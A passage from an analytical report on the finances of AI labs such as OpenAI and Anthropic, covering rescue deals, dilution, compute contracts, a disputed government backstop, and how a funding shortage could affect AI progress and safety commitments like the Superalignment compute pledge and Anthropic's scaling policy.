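| Stability AI | $101 million in its 2022 round | $80 million, plus $400 million of relief from suppliers | Many left before the rescue |
| xAI | $20 billion in its last round | SpaceX shares valued at $250 billion | SpaceX |

All five made their deals while investors were eager to put money into AI. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had large profits and wanted more researchers, and SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public. A start-up in trouble could usually find someone who wanted its staff, its technology or its computing capacity. Character.AI went bankrupt in a weaker market and sold for a much lower price, but it had already lost its founders, so its sale is a poor guide to what an intact lab would sell for.

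A large lab would also be much harder to rescue. The $650 million Microsoft paid in the Inflection deal would cover about five days of OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026. Stability AI's suppliers were able to write off $400 million, but Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft almost 700 times as much. Those three are among the few companies that could afford to take over a leading lab, and they would lose one of their largest customers at the same time.

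Competition law could be another obstacle. The CMA cleared the Inflection deal because few people used Pi, a reason that would not apply to ChatGPT. A regulator might still allow a large cloud company to take over a failing lab if the lab would otherwise close and no other suitable buyer existed. The regulator would have to decide quickly, before the researchers found jobs elsewhere.

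## What labs would cut, sell or postpone if funding dried up

A lab as large as OpenAI cannot count on a rescuer, so if investors stopped funding it, it would first have to cut, sell or postpone things itself. Its choices would depend on what had gone wrong. Share prices might fall while investors kept buying new shares, private investors might stop buying for a year, or lenders might refuse to finance the companies that supply the computing. Each case would affect OpenAI and Anthropic differently, because OpenAI uses up more than $40 billion of cash a year and Anthropic nearly covers its costs.

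### If shares fall but investors still buy

If its valuation falls, a lab can still raise the same sum by selling a larger stake. The table shows this for a raise of $40 billion, the amount OpenAI expects to burn in 2027. The valuations include the new money, and the last column assumes that the lab raises the same sum three times at the same valuation.

| Valuation after the raise | Share of the company sold | Left to existing owners after three raises |
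|---|---|---|
| $1.25 trillion | 3.2% | 91% |
| $500 billion | 8% | 78% |
| $250 billion | 16% | 59% |

A lab could still raise $40 billion at a valuation of $250 billion, a fifth of the $1.25 trillion OpenAI is now asking. The existing owners' shares would then be worth $210 billion. The owners gain from the deal if their shares would be worth less without it, as they almost certainly would be for a lab about to run out of cash. A single $40 billion raise would give new investors more than half of the company only if the valuation fell below $80 billion, 94 per cent less than OpenAI is asking.

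A low share price alone seldom stops a lab from raising money, but a very low one usually means that investors have lost confidence in the lab's growth. They would then expect the lab to sell more shares later and dilute any stake they bought now, so they might refuse to buy at any price.

A fall in valuation affects staff sooner. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $2.6 billion larger than its adjusted loss, and most of the difference was probably pay in shares. At that rate, share pay comes to about $10 billion a year, which is 0.8 per cent of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and 4 per cent at $250 billion. If OpenAI replaced those shares with cash, its expected cash burn in 2027 would rise by a quarter. Anthropic could have paid its $1.1 billion of share awards that quarter in cash and still had $1.4 billion of adjusted profit.

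Shares that employees already hold lose value as well. Suppose a researcher is granted $4 million of shares over four years, priced when the lab was worth $1.25 trillion. If the lab's value fell to $250 billion, the shares would be worth $200,000 a year instead of $1 million. Google or Meta could then hire the researcher for much less than before, unless the lab made up the difference.

### If private funding closes for a year

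OpenAI could get through 2027 on its reported $130 billion without selling any shares. The next table extends the earlier runway calculation, still assuming planned spending of $145 billion. The last column shows how much OpenAI would have to cut to end the year with enough cash for another twelve months.

| Revenue in 2027 | Cash at the end of the year | Runway at that rate | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
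| $105 billion, as forecast | $90 billion | 27 months | None |
| $70 billion | $55 billion | 9 months | $10 billion |
| $50 billion, the present rate | $35 billion | 4 months | $30 billion |

If revenue stopped growing, managers would have to start cutting early in the year, before suppliers and customers began to doubt that OpenAI could pay. A $30 billion cut is about a fifth of planned spending. But if contracts fixed 60 per cent of that spending (an invented share), the whole cut would have to come from the other $58 billion, reducing it by more than half.

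Outsiders know much less about which compute contracts OpenAI could cancel than about which ones Anthropic could. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from a site for investors, counts $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI, most of them without disclosed cancellation terms. It counts $671.5 billion for Anthropic, which cannot normally cancel $441.7 billion of that and can cancel only part of another $218 billion. The site's total for Anthropic is lower than the company's own.

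Anthropic could easily get through a year without new funding. If it stayed at its third-quarter rate, it would have about $49 billion a year to spend on compute, about $21 billion less than the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027. It could cover that shortfall from the roughly $213 billion in cash it has after its listing. The danger would come later, when its commitments rise to an average of $117 billion a year, so a year without funding would mainly be a reason to sign fewer new contracts.

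### If lenders stop and suppliers fail

Croucher warns of much deeper damage if the trouble spreads from valuations to credit. Even a lab with plenty of cash needs someone to build and run its data centres, and many of the builders depend on loans.

Suppose a lab divides its computing evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, and the suppliers that provide a quarter of its computing fail. The lab would have to halve the computing it uses for research to keep serving every customer, or halve the amount of customer use it supports to protect its research.

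Anthropic would be vulnerable too. About half of its compute spending in the third quarter went on short-term contracts with suppliers that could raise their prices or go out of business. Its largest long-term suppliers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, could probably survive a credit squeeze. But Anthropic's operating profit would not make up for chips that other suppliers could no longer provide, so it would lose more of its advantage over OpenAI in a credit squeeze than in a year without new funding.

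Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler sees little near-term contract risk for the large cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He thinks companies that specialise in computing could be more exposed if the shortage eases, because they rely on expensive financing and need customers to keep leasing. Oracle, whose contracts on AIStockWire's list are all with OpenAI, said in November that it had fully funded its OpenAI contract (Dina, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, 2026). That funding should let Oracle finish the data centres, but it would still need OpenAI's payments afterwards.

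If the owner of a finished data centre goes bankrupt, the building can be sold, and the buyer will want the market rent. American bankruptcy law generally lets the owner drop contracts with the court's approval, so a lab that signed a cheap contract could lose it. A lab that signed when rents were high might end up paying less.

Unfinished projects are more at risk. Nvidia first considered guaranteeing roughly $250 billion for OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio, but the guarantee is now $105 billion, according to Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*. It covers lease payments, certain power payments and the value of parts of the finished site if OpenAI defaults. Nvidia puts the total cost of a gigawatt of capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion, so the full 8 gigawatts would cost $400 billion to $480 billion, about four times the guarantee.

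If lenders refused to cover the rest, OpenAI could postpone most of the campus without losing any computing it uses today, since even the first part will not open until 2028. The delay would hurt OpenAI later if customers wanted more computing than it could supply.

### Getting out of contracts

A supplier may accept less money if the alternative is a bankrupt customer. Suppose a lab owes a supplier $10 billion a year for another five years. If the lab failed and the supplier needed six months to find a new tenant at $7 billion a year, the supplier would collect $31.5 billion over the five years, an average of $6.3 billion a year. It would do better to accept any reliable offer from the lab above that average.

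During a shortage of capacity, the supplier could find a new tenant at once, perhaps at a higher price, so it would be willing to release the lab. The lab would stop paying but lose the capacity. A deal is hardest when the supplier owes its own lenders $8 billion a year, because it can't accept $6.3 billion without defaulting, even though refusing may leave it worse off.

OpenAI has already won a large concession from Microsoft, its investor and supplier. In April, the two companies agreed to cap the revenue OpenAI shares with Microsoft at $38 billion, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. The cap will save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030, more than it expects to burn in 2026 and 2027 together. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, so the deal doesn't show what Microsoft would concede to a lab in financial distress. But as a shareholder,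 Microsoft would have more reason to help than a supplier with no stake in the company.

OpenAI also dropped plans to expand its data centre in Abilene, Texas, and turned to leasing cloud capacity, according to the trade site AI Productivity's *OpenAI Cancels Stargate Expansion, Pivots to Cloud Leasing Ahead of IPO*. Sam Altman said of such projects that "so much stuff goes wrong". Leasing needs less cash up front but adds years of rent, so a lab that leases to get through a bad year has less room to cut spending in the next one.

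The simplest way to cut computing costs is to let a contract expire. Microsoft has been switching off computing capacity it rented from Oracle after declining to renew the contract, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts would also let it shed much of its computing quickly if demand fell, whereas cheaper long-term contracts would keep costing money.

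Fixed contracts also limit how much a lab saves by training smaller models. By the earlier rough estimate, OpenAI's final training runs cost about $2.5 billion in 2026, so halving that spending would save about $1.25 billion. Experiments use far more computing, but cutting them weakens future models. Either cut saves cash only if the lab can cancel the computing capacity, rent it to someone else or use it to serve paying customers.

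### Free users, prices and advertising

If each free user cost OpenAI 50 cents a month, an invented figure, closing the free version of ChatGPT would save about a sixth of the $40 billion the company expects to burn in 2027. It would also end most of OpenAI's advertising revenue and cut off its main source of new subscribers. Tighter limits on free use would do less damage but also save less.

OpenAI would have trouble raising prices on its own because many subscribers would probably leave. If every lab were short of money and they all raised prices together, customers would have fewer cheaper alternatives. Google and Meta could still keep their prices low because they have profits from other businesses.

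Business customers also have some bargaining power. In November, Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* described large companies renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers. Sellers normally use these talks to seek larger spending commitments. A lab desperate for cash could instead offer a discount for paying upfront, which would extend its runway but reduce its later income.

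More advertising would bring in money without turning users away. But doubling OpenAI's advertising revenue from its December rate would add only $3 billion a year, and advertisers tend to spend less in a recession. To increase that revenue faster, OpenAI could show more ads or allow them in the sensitive conversations it excluded at the start. Ads in those conversations would give OpenAI more reason to prolong them.

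### Laying off staff or selling the company

Layoffs save AI labs less than one might expect, given how well they pay. If Anthropic cut a tenth of its non-compute spending, which includes staff but here excludes pay in shares, it would save less than $0.5 billion a quarter. Character.AI cut staff before its bankruptcy, but its computing still cost nearly three times as much as its salaries.

A lab might also lose researchers it meant to keep, since those who expect more layoffs can leave for a richer competitor. In the takeovers of 2024, buyers wanted the researchers most, so a lab that waited too long would have less to sell. Managers who think a sale is likely should look for a buyer while the team is intact, but at that point they may still have enough cash to hope for new funding.

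### The dispute over a government "backstop"

A government could help a lab borrow by promising to repay lenders if the lab defaulted. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that such a guarantee could "drop the cost of the financing" and increase the amount the company could borrow. Common Dreams reported that she replied "Exactly" when the interviewer asked if she meant a "federal backstop for chip investment".

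A lower interest rate produces both effects. The developer in the earlier data-centre example pays $2 billion a year on its $8 billion loan at 8 per cent. If a federal guarantee lowered the rate to 5 per cent, the same payments would support a loan of almost $8.7 billion. Taxpayers would carry the risk that lenders had charged for.

Friar retracted the remark within hours. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). She said she had meant that government and industry needed to expand industrial capacity together. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres (Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)). He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that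 make bad decisions.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the US had at least five major frontier companies, and that if one failed, others would take its place (Quartz). Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that other officials confirmed the administration had no plans for a backstop.

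In a letter of November 18, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that the government would have to rescue it. Senator Warren's office (2026) later wrote that OpenAI had asked in March 2025 for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure, and had asked the government in October to extend a semiconductor tax credit to more of the AI supply chain.

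These requests show that OpenAI wanted public help with construction, but they don't prove that it planned to force a rescue, since many industries ask for tax credits. The AI industry already receives federal help. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists tax subsidies, direct investments, faster government adoption of AI and a $1 billion loan to reopen a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres.

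Sacks's argument is stronger for users, who could move to another chatbot, than for lenders, because a competitor that replaced OpenAI would not repay the loans on OpenAI's data centres. In January 2026 Warren and three other senators asked the Treasury to investigate the risks of "complex and opaque" AI debt, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urged by Warren to Probe ‘Opaque’ Data Center Financings* (2026). If that debt threatened banks, the government might have to protect them even if it refused to rescue a lab.

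### Whether slower growth buys time

If labs could afford less new computing, AI might improve more slowly, which would leave more time to make it safe. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much progress would slow. They measure progress by the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. At 50 per cent reliability, this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

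In their model, capability depends on the compute used for training and the quality of the algorithms, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. A slowdown in compute therefore slows both sources of progress, so that:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

These growth rates are logarithmic, so if compute had been tripling every year, halving its growth would mean multiplying it by about 1.7 a year. The time horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven. Moving from eight-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, requires 4.4 doublings, which would take 61 months instead of 31.

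Whitfill and his colleagues also applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending forecasts from 2025, in which growth slows after about 2028. They projected that systems able to complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 per cent reliability, the projected delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

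The model was tested by comparing systems of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, trained with essentially the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with compute much as the model predicts, but two families are limited evidence. When researchers were counted as well as compute, halving compute growth reduced progress by 45 per cent instead of 50.

The most doubtful assumption is that AI systems cannot greatly speed up research without more compute. Anthropic's finding that algorithms have driven most recent progress fits the model, because better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. But if AI researchers learned to get much more from each experiment, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish seems to expect, progress could stay fast even if funding dried up.

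Extra time also helps only if people use it. A lab with 100 safety researchers gets about 260 researcher-years of work in 31 months. If a funding shortage stretches that period to 61 months but the lab cuts the team to 40, it gets only about 200.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI's record shows how easily safety research can lose out on resources. In July 2023 the company formed a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

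The team never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to six people familiar with its work (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI's managers also repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips. The company disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

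Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a later New Yorker investigation in which four people put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute. One researcher said most of it was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told him the commitment had never been realistic.

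OpenAI promised the team a share of the computing it had secured by July 2023, which is hard to compare with a share of its later total use. Suppose it had secured 100 units by then, so that it owed the team 20 units, or 5 a year over four years. If the company's total use then grew from 100 units a year to 300, those 5 units would fall from 5 per cent of the total to less than 2. A share of 1 to 2 per cent therefore doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Kahn's sources provide stronger evidence, because they compared the team's allocation with what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and still found it far too small.

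OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in reply to Leike that the company had to "keep elevating" its safety work. They emphasized rigorous testing of models under development more than theories about future ones. Testing also helps a company avoid releasing a faulty product, so it may be easier to defend in a budget meeting than research that might matter in ten years.

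A shortage of investors' money can't explain what happened to the team. Landymore notes that since ChatGPT's release, OpenAI had usually found it easy to raise more than it sought. But chips were scarce, and the team had to compete with products for them. A year without funding would make that competition harder, and vague promises would be among the easiest to cut.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

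Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. It implied that the company would pause training and release if it could not keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable. The third version, in force since February 24, 2026, drops that commitment. Many of the stronger safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

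Anthropic was not short of money either. It was raising $30 billion at the time, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026). Competition still gave it a financial reason to avoid pauses, since customers might have left for a better model, but its stated concern was that less careful developers would take the lead.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, find this reasoning largely convincing. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old commitment already had an escape clause in case competitors failed to adopt similar safeguards. They prefer honesty about those limits to a promise the company would not keep, and they note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular risk reports. But they worry that without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable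 risks, and that other labs will weaken their own promises without becoming more open.

If a funding drought slowed every competitor, Anthropic would lose less by pausing, but if richer companies kept going, its reason for continuing would be as strong as before. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will not slow frontier model development on its own.

A pause or a longer test is also harder to afford when cash is low. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 per cent, the company loses nearly $0.6 billion in sales for each month of delay. Anthropic can afford that with more than $200 billion in the bank, but a lab with four months of cash might decide to release the model and fix its problems later. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a promise would be most useful when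 managers were looking for things to cut.

### Fewer labs and smaller donations

If independent labs ran out of money, companies such as Google and Meta, which can fund AI research from their other businesses, would do more of the remaining research. With fewer developers, it might be easier to agree on limits, and each would have fewer rivals to race against. But a few companies would make most of the decisions, and researchers who disagreed with them would have fewer places to go. The surviving companies would also be the ones with the most money, and they might not be the most careful.

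Safety research outside the labs could also lose funding. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owned 26 per cent of OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025. If it still owned that much, its stake would be worth $325 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and $65 billion at $250 billion. If it gave away 5 per cent of its stake's value each year, that drop would reduce its annual giving from about $16 billion to about $3 billion, though only part of either sum would go to AI safety. Anthropic's employees, whose donations the company matches, would also have less to give.

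So donors whose wealth is in lab shares would become poorer just when labs were cutting their own safety work. But independent research costs so little that a lab could keep funding it even while making deep cuts. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, and said the gift helped make the fund one of the largest of its kind. OpenAI expects to burn that much cash about every hour and a half in 2026.
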